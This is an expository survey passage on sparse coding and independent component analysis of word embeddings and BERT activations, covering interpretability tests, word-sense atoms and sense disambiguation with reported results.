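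These later studies use the code differently. In the early work, x was an image, a sound or a document, and the code was an input to a classifier, so a dictionary of random patches was acceptable if the accuracy was high. In interpretability, x describes the behaviour or internal state of an already trained network, and researchers read the atoms as an explanation of it, so a randomly chosen activation vector would be a poor atom even if a classifier could use it well.

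## Sparse and independent dimensions in word embeddings

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, typically of 50 to 500 numbers, that an algorithm learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. In word2vec's skip-gram method, published in 2013, every word has one vector w for its own occurrences and another vector c for its occurrences as a neighbour of other words. For each pair of words that appear close together in the training text, the algorithm raises

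log σ(w·c) + Σ log σ(−w·c′)

where σ is the sigmoid function and each c′ belongs to a word drawn at random. Words that occur together therefore get large inner products, and random pairs get small ones. GloVe, published in 2014, instead fits the inner products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, with an added constant for each word.

Both objectives depend on the vectors only through their inner products, and rotating all the vectors together does not change these. Suppose a word's vector is (1, 0) and a context's vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their inner product is 0.6. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99), whose inner product is still 0.6. The word's vector now has two nonzero coordinates instead of one, but the value of either objective is the same as before. Neither objective therefore favors embeddings whose individual coordinates have a meaning.

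Rotating an embedding preserves the distances and angles between words, so an embedding can be very good at finding similar words even when its coordinates are unreadable. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists the words with the largest absolute values on several GloVe coordinates, and one list includes "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational". Sparse coding does not depend on the original axes, because if the data rotate, the atoms can rotate with them and the codes stay the same.

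### The word intrusion test

Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the word intrusion test in 2009 for topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics. In the usual version for embeddings, the experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on one dimension and adds an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension that ranks in the top 10% of another. Human judges then try to pick out the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity".

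An automatic version uses distances between vectors instead of judges. It divides the average distance between the top words and the intruder by the average distance among the top words, so a higher ratio means a more coherent dimension. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) uses the top five words and ten random intruders per dimension.

The test covers only the top few words of a dimension. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compares dimensions with 110 categories of words and points out that a dense dimension may represent one category, a few categories, or many categories weakly. A dimension that mixes two categories can still pass if its top four words all come from one of them. The score also depends on how the experimenter chooses the dimensions and intruders.

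A more basic problem is that a dimension can be coherent without being one of the components that make up the embeddings. The words with the largest inner products with the vector for "dog" will mostly be related to dogs, so that direction would probably pass the test. The directions of many other common words would probably pass too, whether or not they belong to a true dictionary.

### Non-negative and overcomplete codes

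Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding in 2012. It factorises word co-occurrence statistics with a sparsity penalty and no negative coefficients. Subramanian and colleagues justify both constraints with studies in which people listed the properties of things. People named only a few properties and rarely mentioned absent ones. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty.

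Faruqui and colleagues started from finished embeddings, so they did not need the original text. They minimised, over D and the codes,

Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁) + τ‖D‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of word i, and the last term keeps the atoms from growing. Ordinary gradient steps would leave many coefficients small but not zero. They therefore tracked each coefficient's average gradient from the reconstruction error, and set the coefficient to zero whenever that average was no larger than λ in absolute value.

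They applied the method to four published sets of vectors. The table gives the share of zeros in the codes, the implied average number of nonzero coefficients per word, and the average score on seven tasks. One task compares word similarities with human ratings, and the other six are classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Atoms | Zeros | Nonzero per word | Score before | Score after |
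|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 270 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 10 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 67 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Average | | | | | 71.0 | 75.2 |

A code that is more than 90% zeros can still have many nonzero coefficients. The code for a GloVe word has about 270 on average, almost as many as the 300 numbers in the original vector, so it can't be read as a short list of properties. The number of active atoms also varies widely between words. In the global context codes, three animal words shared 102 active atoms, ten times the average number per word.

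The average score rose by 4.2 points, but most of the gain came from the two sets of short vectors. Longer vectors give a linear classifier more features, which may explain part of the improvement. Faruqui and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of making vectors sparse or binary, and both lowered the average, to 69.0 and 69.8. But both methods kept the original vector length, and the researchers did not test longer dense vectors, so the experiment does not separate the effect of sparsity from that of length. In a non-negative version, they replaced every nonzero coefficient with 1, and knowing only which atoms were active was enough to raise the average on these tasks 4.8 points above that of the original vectors.

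For the intrusion test they took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set of vectors and showed the resulting 100 questions to three judges. Average accuracy rose from 57% for the original dimensions to 71% for the sparse ones. Agreement between judges rose from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. (The text of the paper describes the rise from 57% to 71% as one in agreement, but the table shows that these figures are accuracies.)

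### SPINE

SPINE replaces sparse inference with an autoencoder that turns 300-dimensional GloVe or word2vec vectors into codes with 1,000 units. Each activation z lies between 0 and 1, because the encoder uses a ReLU capped at 1. Training adds some noise to the input and minimises

reconstruction error + Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)² + average over words of Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ)

where ρₕ is the average activation of unit h. The second term penalises units whose average exceeds 0.15. It resembles the penalty in Ng's lecture notes, except that it never pushes a rarely active unit back up.

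The third term penalizes units that meet their target by being weakly active all the time. A unit at 0.5 for each of four words has the same average as a unit at 1 for two words and 0 for the others. The term adds 0.25 per word to the loss in the first case and nothing in the second, so it pushes activations towards 0 or 1. Subramanian and colleagues call the network a k-sparse autoencoder, but unlike Makhzani and Frey's, it does not select the k largest activations, so the number of active units can vary from word to word.

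They ran a larger intrusion test, with 300 randomly chosen dimensions per method and three paid online workers per question. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer.

| Starting vectors | Original dimensions | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The workers did little better than guessing on the original dimensions, as expected from the rotation argument. Faruqui and colleagues had measured 57% accuracy, but they tested only the dimensions with the highest variance. Their multilingual vectors also came from matrix factorisations whose axes are not arbitrary.

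The large gap between the two sparse methods is harder to interpret, because the comparison favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence while limiting reconstruction error. They ran the older method with 1,000 atoms instead of 3,000 and with its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for a word similarity task.

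More coherent dimensions did not always make the vectors more useful. SPINE beat the original GloVe vectors on six of seven tasks but beat word2vec on only three of seven. With 2,000 or more units, coherence improved further but task performance dropped severely. Subramanian and colleagues note that in the extreme case of one unit per word, the codes would be highly interpretable but significantly worse on the tasks.

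The learned dimensions may also be unstable. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, trained SPINE twice and report that only 7% of the top five dimensions overlapped. They do not explain how they matched the dimensions of the two runs, and without matching, even identical dictionaries would show little overlap if their dimensions were in a different order.

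### Real words as atoms

The atoms of a learned dictionary have no names, so someone has to work out what each one means. Templeton (2020) avoided this in *Word Equations* by using the embeddings of 3,000 real words as the dictionary. Templeton chose the words greedily from about 11,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, favoring those similar to many others but different from those already chosen, and added 11 grammatical vectors, including the mean of all nouns and the average difference between singular and plural. Templeton then used FISTA to compute the codes, which had about 20 nonzero entries per word at the main setting.

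Each code expresses a word as a weighted sum of atoms. Leaving out the grammatical vectors, "Churchill" is 0.84 × "wartime" + 0.40 × "quotation" + 0.36 × "statesman" plus smaller terms, including −0.14 × "astronomer". An atom's label only hints at what the atom represents. The largest term for "carbon" is 0.79 × "nitrogen", but nitrogen is not part of the meaning of carbon, so the atom must stand for something the two words share. The atom "shall" had a positive weight in a classifier of film reviews, which made no sense until Templeton looked at the atom's top words. They included "henceforth", "herein" and "hereby", so the atom represents a formal tone.

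The short codes lost a lot of information. Templeton tested them on analogies, such as finding "queen" from "king" − "man" + "woman".

| Vectors | Nonzero entries | Accuracy on analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Original fastText vectors | 300 | 88% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' method | 136 | 65% |
| Word equations, weaker penalty | 127 | 50% |
| Dense vectors reconstructed from those codes | 300 | 83% |
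| Word equations, main setting | 20 | 20% |
| Dense vectors reconstructed from those codes | 300 | 33% |

With the weaker penalty, accuracy was 50% for the codes but 83% for the vectors reconstructed from them, so the codes had kept most of the information even though adding and subtracting them did not work well. Sparse inference is not linear, so the code of a sum is generally not the sum of the codes. Templeton also notes that similar dense vectors can receive very different sparse codes. Classification suffered much less, and on film reviews a simple classifier reached 86.5% with the 20-entry codes, compared with 85.4% with the original vectors.

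In Templeton's intrusion test, accuracy was 31% for the original dimensions, 77% for Faruqui and colleagues' method and 80% for the word equations, rising to 84% when the judges also saw the word that labelled the dimension. The SPINE study reported only 28% and 42% for Faruqui and colleagues' method. Templeton used different starting vectors and 3,000 atoms, chose test words from a filtered list of common words and did not require the intruder to rank highly on another dimension. Scores from different intrusion tests are therefore not comparable.

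The difference between 77% and 80% is within the margin of error, so a dictionary of existing word vectors did about as well as an optimised one. Coates and Ng had similarly found that random image patches worked almost as well as learned atoms for classification. High coherence is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the true atoms.

### Independent components of words

After whitening, independent component analysis (ICA) only has to find a rotation, which it does by searching for non-Gaussian directions. This addresses the rotation problem directly, because two embeddings that differ by a rotation, or by any other invertible linear transformation, have the same independent components up to order and sign.

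Before word2vec existed, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen applied ICA to counts of how often each word occurred in the context of others (*WordICA*, 2010). They point out that PCA and factor analysis identify underlying factors only up to a rotation, which is not enough if each component should be meaningful by itself. They reported that the ICA components matched traditional linguistic categories, while those from singular value decomposition were hard to interpret.

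In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) ran FastICA on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. About 70% of the components were one-sided, meaning that the component had the same sign in most of the words for which it was the strongest. They suspect that the remaining components are mostly noise. Some components were very narrow, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David.

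Multiplying two components finds words that have both properties. The top words for the product of a "sound" component and an "animals" component included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

In Musil and Mareček's intrusion test, three judges found the intruder in 42% of the questions for ICA and 31% for the original dimensions. The test covered both directions of each component. If only one direction has a meaning and judges guess on the other, even perfect components would score about 60%, so the fair comparison for 42% would then be 60%, not 100%. The ranking was similar when the language model GPT-3.5 answered the questions, finding 467 of 1,024 intruders for ICA, 292 for the original dimensions and 274 for PCA. Because GPT-3.5 tended to choose words at certain positions, they repeated each question with the intruder in each of the five positions.

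### Components shared across languages and images

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, asked whether separately trained embeddings have the same components. They ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, and used translations to match each English component to the most strongly correlated component in each other language. Many matched well, including components for first names, plants, meals, and ships and the sea. PCA components matched much less clearly.

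They found similar matches between fastText and BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and between fastText and five image models. One image model had been trained to align pictures with text, so its agreement with word vectors was unsurprising, but two others without that training also aligned well.

Translation is a stricter test of how much structure the languages share. The table gives the proportion of English words whose top candidate translation was correct, averaged over five languages. The last column shows the results after randomly rotating and rescaling each language's vectors.

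| Method | Original vectors | After random transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map fitted to translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Rotation fitted to translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The random transformation hardly affected ICA, as the theory predicts. With 50,000 words per language, 19.5% is far above chance. ICA was comparable to only one supervised method, the fitted rotation, and only after the random transformation, although Yamagiwa and colleagues describe it as comparable to the supervised methods. On the original vectors, the fitted maps were right more than four times as often as ICA. The languages therefore share many components, but matching components captures only part of what their embeddings have in common.

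### Sparse codes compared with independent components

ICA has no sparsity penalty, but it gives a similar description of words. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that "ferrari" has large values on one component for cars and another for Italian things. When they kept only the largest components of each word and set the rest to zero, the ICA vectors preserved word similarities and analogies better on average than other whitened versions of the same vectors. This fits the earlier result that ICA and sparse coding can coincide when the dictionary is complete. The one-sided components that Musil and Mareček found also support using non-negative codes, because ICA does not require components to be one-sided.

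The automatic intrusion score was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax (a rotation from factor analysis), 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for symmetric whitening. Whitened versions of the same vectors differ only by a rotation, which preserves distances, so the scores differ because of the choice of axes. None of these studies gave the same judges both independent components and overcomplete sparse codes, so it is unclear which are easier to interpret.

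ICA is an invertible linear transformation, so it loses no information, and adding and subtracting word vectors still works. Its results were also fairly repeatable. When Musil and Mareček ran it twice on the same embeddings, a large proportion of the components correlated strongly with exactly one component from the other run. The components are only approximately independent, however, and *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the dependencies that remain.

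ICA's main limitation is again the number of components. It can find at most 300 in a 300-dimensional embedding, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words probably involves many more distinct properties. An overcomplete dictionary can represent more of them. In SPINE's codes for word2vec, for example, "remote" activates one unit for villages and huts, another for mountainous and poor regions, and a third for buttons and keyboards.

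## Word senses as sums of atoms

An embedding such as word2vec has only one vector for an ambiguous word like "remote". Many researchers had assumed that one vector could not represent several senses, and some trained a separate vector for each sense. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue instead that an ambiguous word's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if they were separate words. For "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, this means

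v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

They derived the claim from a model of how text is generated, tested it, and then used sparse coding to search for the senses. The 2018 journal version of the paper replaced the original theorem with a new one.

### From contexts to word vectors

In the model, every point in a text has a momentary topic, which is a vector c called the discourse. In the original model, c wanders slowly over a sphere in a random walk. The version for word senses simply draws c for each window of n words from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. Each word w in the window then appears with probability

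Pr(w | c) = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

where Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If c has an inner product of 3 with "trousers" and 0 with "scoreline", "trousers" is e³, or about 20, times as likely to appear. Arora and colleagues also assume that Z_c is roughly proportional to exp(‖c‖²), so that it depends only on the length of c. This is plausible if word vectors point in all directions about equally often.

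There are two ways to estimate the discourse. Given only the word w, its expected value is (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w. Given the whole window, it is (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of the window's word vectors. The second estimate, averaged over all windows that contain w, must equal the first, which gives

v_w ≈ A × (average word vector in the windows that contain w)

with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹. The matrix A is the same for every word.

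A multiplies a vector's component by n(1 + 2λ)/(1 + 2nλ) along a direction in which discourses have variance λ. For windows of n = 20 words, this factor is about 1.5 when λ = 1 and 4.8 when λ = 0.1. The matrix therefore reduces the relative influence of the most common discourses, and so of words such as "with" and "the". The researchers grouped 1,000 Wikipedia windows containing "access" into five clusters. The words nearest to one cluster's centre were "and", "a", "to" and "the", but after the centre was multiplied by A, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

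Arora and colleagues tested this step by fitting A on two-thirds of the words in a GloVe embedding and predicting the vectors of the other third from their contexts. They used weighted averages that gave frequent words less influence. With a million Wikipedia paragraphs, the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without A.

### A word with a 70/30 split

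The theorem about senses follows because A is linear. Suppose "tie" occurs 1,000 times, 700 times as a garment and 300 times as a drawn match. If the average context is u₁ for the garment and u₂ for the match, the average over all 1,000 windows is 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂. Multiplying by A gives

v(tie) ≈ 0.7Au₁ + 0.3Au₂ ≈ 0.7v(tie₁) + 0.3v(tie₂)

If the two sense vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word's vector is (0.7, 0.3). Its cosine similarity is 0.92 with the garment sense and 0.39 with the match sense. In general, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, and the approximation improves as the corpus grows. Under the model, GloVe and word2vec vectors are linear transformations of the vectors v_w, so the same sum holds for them.

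However, these assumptions can hold only approximately. If both senses of "tie" follow the model, the probability of the word is a sum of two exponentials, which a single vector can't reproduce exactly unless the two sense vectors are identical.

The first version of the paper gave different weights. In the main experiment, the researchers replaced two random words with one new word throughout the corpus and trained a vector for it. The new vector was close to the plane through the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1, and the other word, if it was r times rarer, had a weight of about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r. For a 70/30 split, the weights would be about 1 and 0.82 instead of 0.7 and 0.3.

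The rare sense gets a larger weight than its share of uses because the embedding objective takes a logarithm. Suppose the match sense makes up 30% of the uses of "tie", and "scoreline" occurs near it 50 times as often as chance would predict but never near the garment sense. Then "scoreline" occurs near "tie" as a whole 15 times as often as chance would predict. The logarithm falls only from 3.9 to 2.7, whereas a weight of 0.3 would reduce it to 1.2. The larger weight makes rare senses easier to find, because a sense with a tiny weight would be hard to distinguish from noise.

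### Artificial and real ambiguous words

For the 2018 version, Arora and colleagues again merged random pairs of words and compared the trained vectors with the frequency-weighted sums. The table gives results for GloVe and for SN, their own embedding method. The error is the squared distance between the two vectors, divided by the squared length of the predicted one.

| Pairs merged | GloVe cosine | GloVe error | SN cosine | SN error |
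|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Merging 30,000 pairs replaces about 90% of the vocabulary. Most of an artificial word's neighbours are then artificial too, so the original vectors are no longer a good standard for comparison. The results for ten pairs are therefore the cleanest, but even there a cosine of 0.91 does not confirm the weights, because quite different weights can score as high. In the 70/30 example, the garment vector alone has a cosine of 0.92 with the predicted sum, and a sum with weights 1 and 0.82 has a cosine of 0.96.

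The second test used real senses from WordNet, a hand-built database that gives definitions and example sentences for each sense of a word. The researchers turned the text for each sense into a vector, using the same weighted averaging and the matrix A. They measured the cosine between a word's vector and the nearest point in the span of its sense vectors (the set of all their weighted sums). The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for skip-gram and 0.76 for SN.

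In 300 dimensions, a random vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the span of three others, so the senses account for much of each word's vector. But a cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 corresponds to only 52% to 58% of the squared length. The span also allows any weights, including negative ones, so this test does not check the frequencies.

### Why the atoms have to be shared

Even if the sum were exact and the weights were known, a word's vector alone would not determine its sense vectors. For example, (0.7, 0.3) equals both 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) and 0.7 × (0.4, 0.3) + 0.3 × (1.4, 0.3).

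Other words provide the missing information. If "shoe" and "jacket" lie near (1, 0) and "team" and "score" lie near (0, 1), atoms in those two directions can represent all four words and "tie" as well. An atom along (0.7, 0.3) would represent "tie" perfectly but be of little use for other words. When a dictionary has far fewer atoms than words, the words have to share atoms, which favours the two shared directions over one specific to "tie". Arora and colleagues call the learned atoms discourse atoms because, in their model, a direction in the embedding space corresponds to a topic. The clothing atom then substitutes for the unknown vector of tie₁.

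They trained 300-dimensional SN vectors on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then learned the atoms from those vectors with K-SVD, the alternating method that updates one atom at a time. The dictionary had about 2,000 atoms, and each word could use at most five. Most coefficients were non-negative even though the algorithm allowed negative ones.

Allowing more atoms per word did not reveal more senses. The atoms in a word's code tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of their coefficients add up to at most roughly the squared length of the word's vector. Five equal coefficients could each be 0.45 times the vector's length, but twenty could each be only 0.22 times it, and small coefficients are hard to distinguish from noise. Varying the limit on atoms with a word's frequency did not improve the results either.

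The words nearest to an atom show what it represents. These are the five atoms for "tie" and for "spring", with three nearby words each.

| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

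The atoms for "tie" separate clothes from sport, and those for "spring" separate machine parts from rivers. But atoms don't correspond one to one with senses. Two atoms for "tie" concern sport, and at least two for "spring" concern the time of year. Another atom for "tie" concerns opera singers, who have no obvious connection with the word. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two in a code are often mistakes.

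### Picking out the right senses

Arora and colleagues devised a test, which they call a police lineup, to measure how well the atoms capture word senses. College students collected eight related words for each of the 704 WordNet senses of 200 ambiguous words. One sense of "axe", for example, was represented by "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". The test mixes a word's true senses with senses of other words, and an algorithm or person has to pick out the true ones.

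When the algorithm chose four of 20 candidates for each word, its precision was 65% and its recall was 75%. About 2.6 of the four choices were correct, and each word had an average of 3.5 true senses. Random guessing would give a precision of about 18% and a recall of 20%. Graduate students who were not native English speakers scored about as well as the algorithm, and native speakers did better.

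The score depends on the word's own vector as well as its atoms. The algorithm compares each candidate with both, because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to represent all senses, and it also adds the atoms of inflected forms such as "ties" and "tied". Precision and recall were 2.3 and 5.8 points lower with GloVe vectors, and 25 and 28 points lower with non-negative sparse embeddings.

A second test came from SemEval 2010, a public competition in language processing. For each ambiguous word, a program must group about 40 short texts by sense. The atom method estimates which of the word's atoms each text uses and represents the text by the average of those atoms, weighted by probability. It then groups these vectors with a version of k-means. The table compares the atom method with a 2017 method by Mu and colleagues on two measures of agreement with the true groups. The V-measure tends to favour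 many clusters, while the F-score tends to favour few.

| Clusters | Method | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mu and colleagues | 7.3 | 57.14 |
| 2 | Discourse atoms | 6.1 | 58.55 |
| 5 | Mu and colleagues | 14.5 | 44.07 |
| 5 | Discourse atoms | 11.5 | 46.38 |

The atoms had the lower V-measure and the higher F-score in both comparisons, although the paper's text reverses the two-cluster result. Of two older methods that train a vector for each sense, the first had a V-measure of 10.6 and an F-score of 38.05, and the second had 9.0 and 47.26. The atoms beat the first method on both measures with five clusters, and beat the second with four clusters, when their V-measure was 9.9 and their F-score was 51.85.

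A third test compared similarity scores for pairs of words in given contexts with human ratings. The correlation was 0.652 for the atoms, 0.622 for ordinary skip-gram vectors and 0.657 for the best competitor, which had retrained its vectors on the corpus. The atoms nearly matched the best competitor even though K-SVD derives them from finished word vectors, without using the original text.

### Coarse atoms and repeated runs

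About 100 of the 2,000 atoms seemed meaningless. They either appeared in the codes of very many words or had no words close to them. Arora and colleagues excluded these atoms and suggested that they absorb patterns due to grammar and very common words, which the model does not describe.

They chose the number of atoms by running the algorithm several times from different random starts. A large fraction of the atoms in one dictionary had a very close match in another, and merging the duplicates left a dictionary of about the same size. This overlap shows that the random start has a limited influence on the atoms, but every run used the same word vectors, so another corpus might produce different ones.

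Adding more atoms does not make them as fine as dictionary senses. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) report that the atoms become repetitive beyond a few thousand. Their paper, *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, is a follow-up with two of the same researchers. They kept the 2,000 or so atoms and added a step called sense purification. For each word and each of its atoms, this step searches for a small set of words that are close to one another, to the word and to the atom.

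The French word "dalle" (flagstone or slab) shows why the extra step helps. When Khodak and colleagues matched it against the senses of its English translations, the same atom was the best match for two senses of "flag". The purified sets separated these senses, since one set contained words for pennants and the other contained words for paving and tiling. The method could also distinguish the Fox television channel from the Fox film company.

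### Word factors

In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and two colleagues, including Olshausen, used a different form of sparse coding to examine word vectors. Their method requires non-negative coefficients and uses an L1 penalty, so the number of active atoms can vary from word to word. They learned 1,000 atoms, which they call word factors, from 300-dimensional vectors, sampling words in proportion to their frequency.

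To name a factor, they listed the words with the largest coefficients on it, weighted by frequency, until the list accounted for 20% of the total. One list began with "hospital", "medical" and "physician", and another contained only superlatives such as "strongest" and "funniest". The factors are not copies of existing words; for twelve named examples, the cosine similarity with the closest word was between 0.56 and 0.80.

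Zhang and colleagues could not interpret just under 10% of the factors. Some of these were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others grouped rare or common words regardless of meaning. The researchers suspect that sampling by frequency may have caused some of these factors.

The four largest factors of "apple" are "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". The first relates to the company Apple and the other three describe different aspects of the fruit, so a factor can be a property as well as a sense. Factors can also be grammatical, such as "past tense", which "won" combines with "match", "award" and "sports".

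A word's factors also depend on the embedding's training text and method. "King" has a "bedding" factor in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, where the word often describes a size of bed, but not in vectors trained on Wikipedia. In Wikipedia, "king" occurs with words for royalty more than 30 times as often as with words for bedding. The theorem about senses would predict this, because a ratio of 30 to 1 gives the rarer sense a weight of about 0.03. In fastText, which builds word vectors partly from fragments of words, "sing" has an unusually strong factor for forms ending in "-ing".

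### Groups of factors and edited vectors

Several factors often have similar meanings and tend to be active for the same words. Zhang and colleagues grouped them in three steps:

1. Divide each factor's coefficients by their typical size, and average the product of every pair of factors over the vocabulary, weighted by word frequency.
2. Keep only the largest values for each factor, which leaves a network of factors that are often active together.
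3. Divide the network into groups with strong internal links, using a standard method called spectral clustering.

They used the groups to correct analogies. For "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to what?", ordinary vector arithmetic gives the word nearest to "Greece" − "Athens" + "Beijing", which was "Shanghai" rather than "China". The corrected method also requires the answer to be more active on the relevant group than the words on the other side of the relation. For example, "queen" must have a higher value on the "female" group than the male words in that part of the test.

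| Vectors | Vector arithmetic | With factor groups |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| word2vec, continuous bag of words | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| fastText | 74.4% | 75.9% |

Accuracy fell in only three of the 56 combinations of embedding and question type, probably because the clustering had separated factors that belonged together. But the comparison favored the corrected method, which is given the relation behind each set of questions and uses other words from that set, whereas vector arithmetic uses only the three words in the question. The gains show that the factors contain information about these relations, but not that using factors answers analogies better in general.

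Zhang and colleagues also added factors directly to word vectors and looked up the word nearest to each sum. They multiplied each factor by 4 before adding it, because the factors have length 1 and the average word vector has length 7.2.

| Edited vector | Nearest word |
|---|---|
| king + 4 × "female" | queen |
| good + 4 × "superlative" | best |
| hospital + 4 × "vehicle" | ambulance |
| soldier − 4 × "military" | man |
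| unwise + 4 × "negative prefix" | prudent |

The first four results are what the factors' names suggest. The last is odd, because adding a negative prefix to a word that already has one should not produce its opposite. The published examples were a selection and do not give a success rate. If a factor is orthogonal to a word vector of average length, the edited vector still has a cosine of 0.87 with the original. The result of an edit is therefore usually a word that was already close to the original, such as "queen" for "king".

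Zhang and colleagues note that these embeddings ignore the sentence in which a word occurs. "Apple" therefore has the same factors in a recipe as in a phone review. The same limit applies to the discourse atoms.

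## First sparse codes of transformer activations

Like word2vec, a transformer starts with one vector per word, but each of its layers changes that vector according to the surrounding text. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that was trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides. Its base version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and its large version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

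A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. Through a residual connection, also known as a skip connection, it adds its own output to that vector:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + change computed by the layer

The vector after layer 8 therefore contains the starting vector plus eight layers of changes, though only roughly in BERT, which also rescales the vector after each addition. If a change is orthogonal to the vector and equally long, their sum is 1.41 times as long, so restoring the original length shrinks the older part to 0.71 of its size. Early contributions tend to fade gradually.

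In a transformer, each data point for sparse coding is an occurrence of a word rather than the word itself. A text of 800,000 words gives about 20 million vectors in BERT-large, counting the input and all 24 layers. An ambiguous word such as "tie" no longer needs one code that covers all its senses, because each occurrence can have its own. Researchers now have to read passages, not just a list of words, to work out what an atom represents.

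### Linking atoms to word senses

Berend (2020), in *Sparsity Makes Sense*, used sparse codes to decide which sense a word has in a given sentence. The training text was SemCor, in which people had labelled 226,036 of 802,443 tokens with senses from WordNet. The method has five steps:

1. Run the text through the large BERT and scale each token's vector to length 1.
2. Learn a dictionary of 3,000 atoms with non-negative coefficients and an L1 penalty of 0.05. The sense labels play no part in this step.
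3. For every atom and sense, add up the atom's coefficients over all tokens with that sense. Divide by the grand total, which gives a table of joint probabilities p(atom, sense).
4. Score each pair by log[p(atom, sense) / (p(atom) · p(sense))], divided by −log p(atom, sense), and replace negative scores with zero.
5. For a new token, infer the code with the same dictionary, multiply each coefficient by its atom's score for a sense, and add up the results. Choose the sense with the highest total among those that WordNet lists for the word.

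The score in step 4 is normalised pointwise mutual information. Suppose an atom has 0.2% of all coefficient weight but 25% of the weight on tokens with a particular sense. The second share is 125 times the first, and the natural logarithm of 125 is 4.83. The score is this logarithm divided by the negative logarithm of the pair's joint probability. If the joint probability is 0.001, the score is 4.83/6.91 = 0.70. If the sense is 100 times rarer and the atom still has 25% of its weight, the score is 4.83/11.51 = 0.42. Without the division, both pairs would score 4.83, although the second is based on far fewer examples.

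The table gives F-scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on five standard test sets combined, with 7,253 test cases.

| Method | F-score |
|---|---|
| Always the most frequent sense | 65.2 |
| Dense BERT vectors averaged by sense | 73.8 |
| The same, with definitions and static word vectors added | 75.4 |
| GlossBERT, a BERT fine-tuned for this task | 77.0 |
| Sparse codes, SemCor only | 75.7 |
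| Sparse codes, with WordNet definitions added | 76.8 |
| Sparse codes, with sense-labelled definitions added as well | 78.8 |

The best result, 78.8, depends partly on extra training data. The closest comparison with a dense method is 75.7 against 73.8, since both use BERT vectors and SemCor. Berend also built a dense baseline from the same vectors, and the sparse codes did significantly better with 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000 atoms. *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (Berend, 2023) reports a similar comparison on another English test. In the last four layers of BERT, the dense vectors scored between 73.6 and 74.9, and the sparse codes scored 2.6 to 3.4 points higher.

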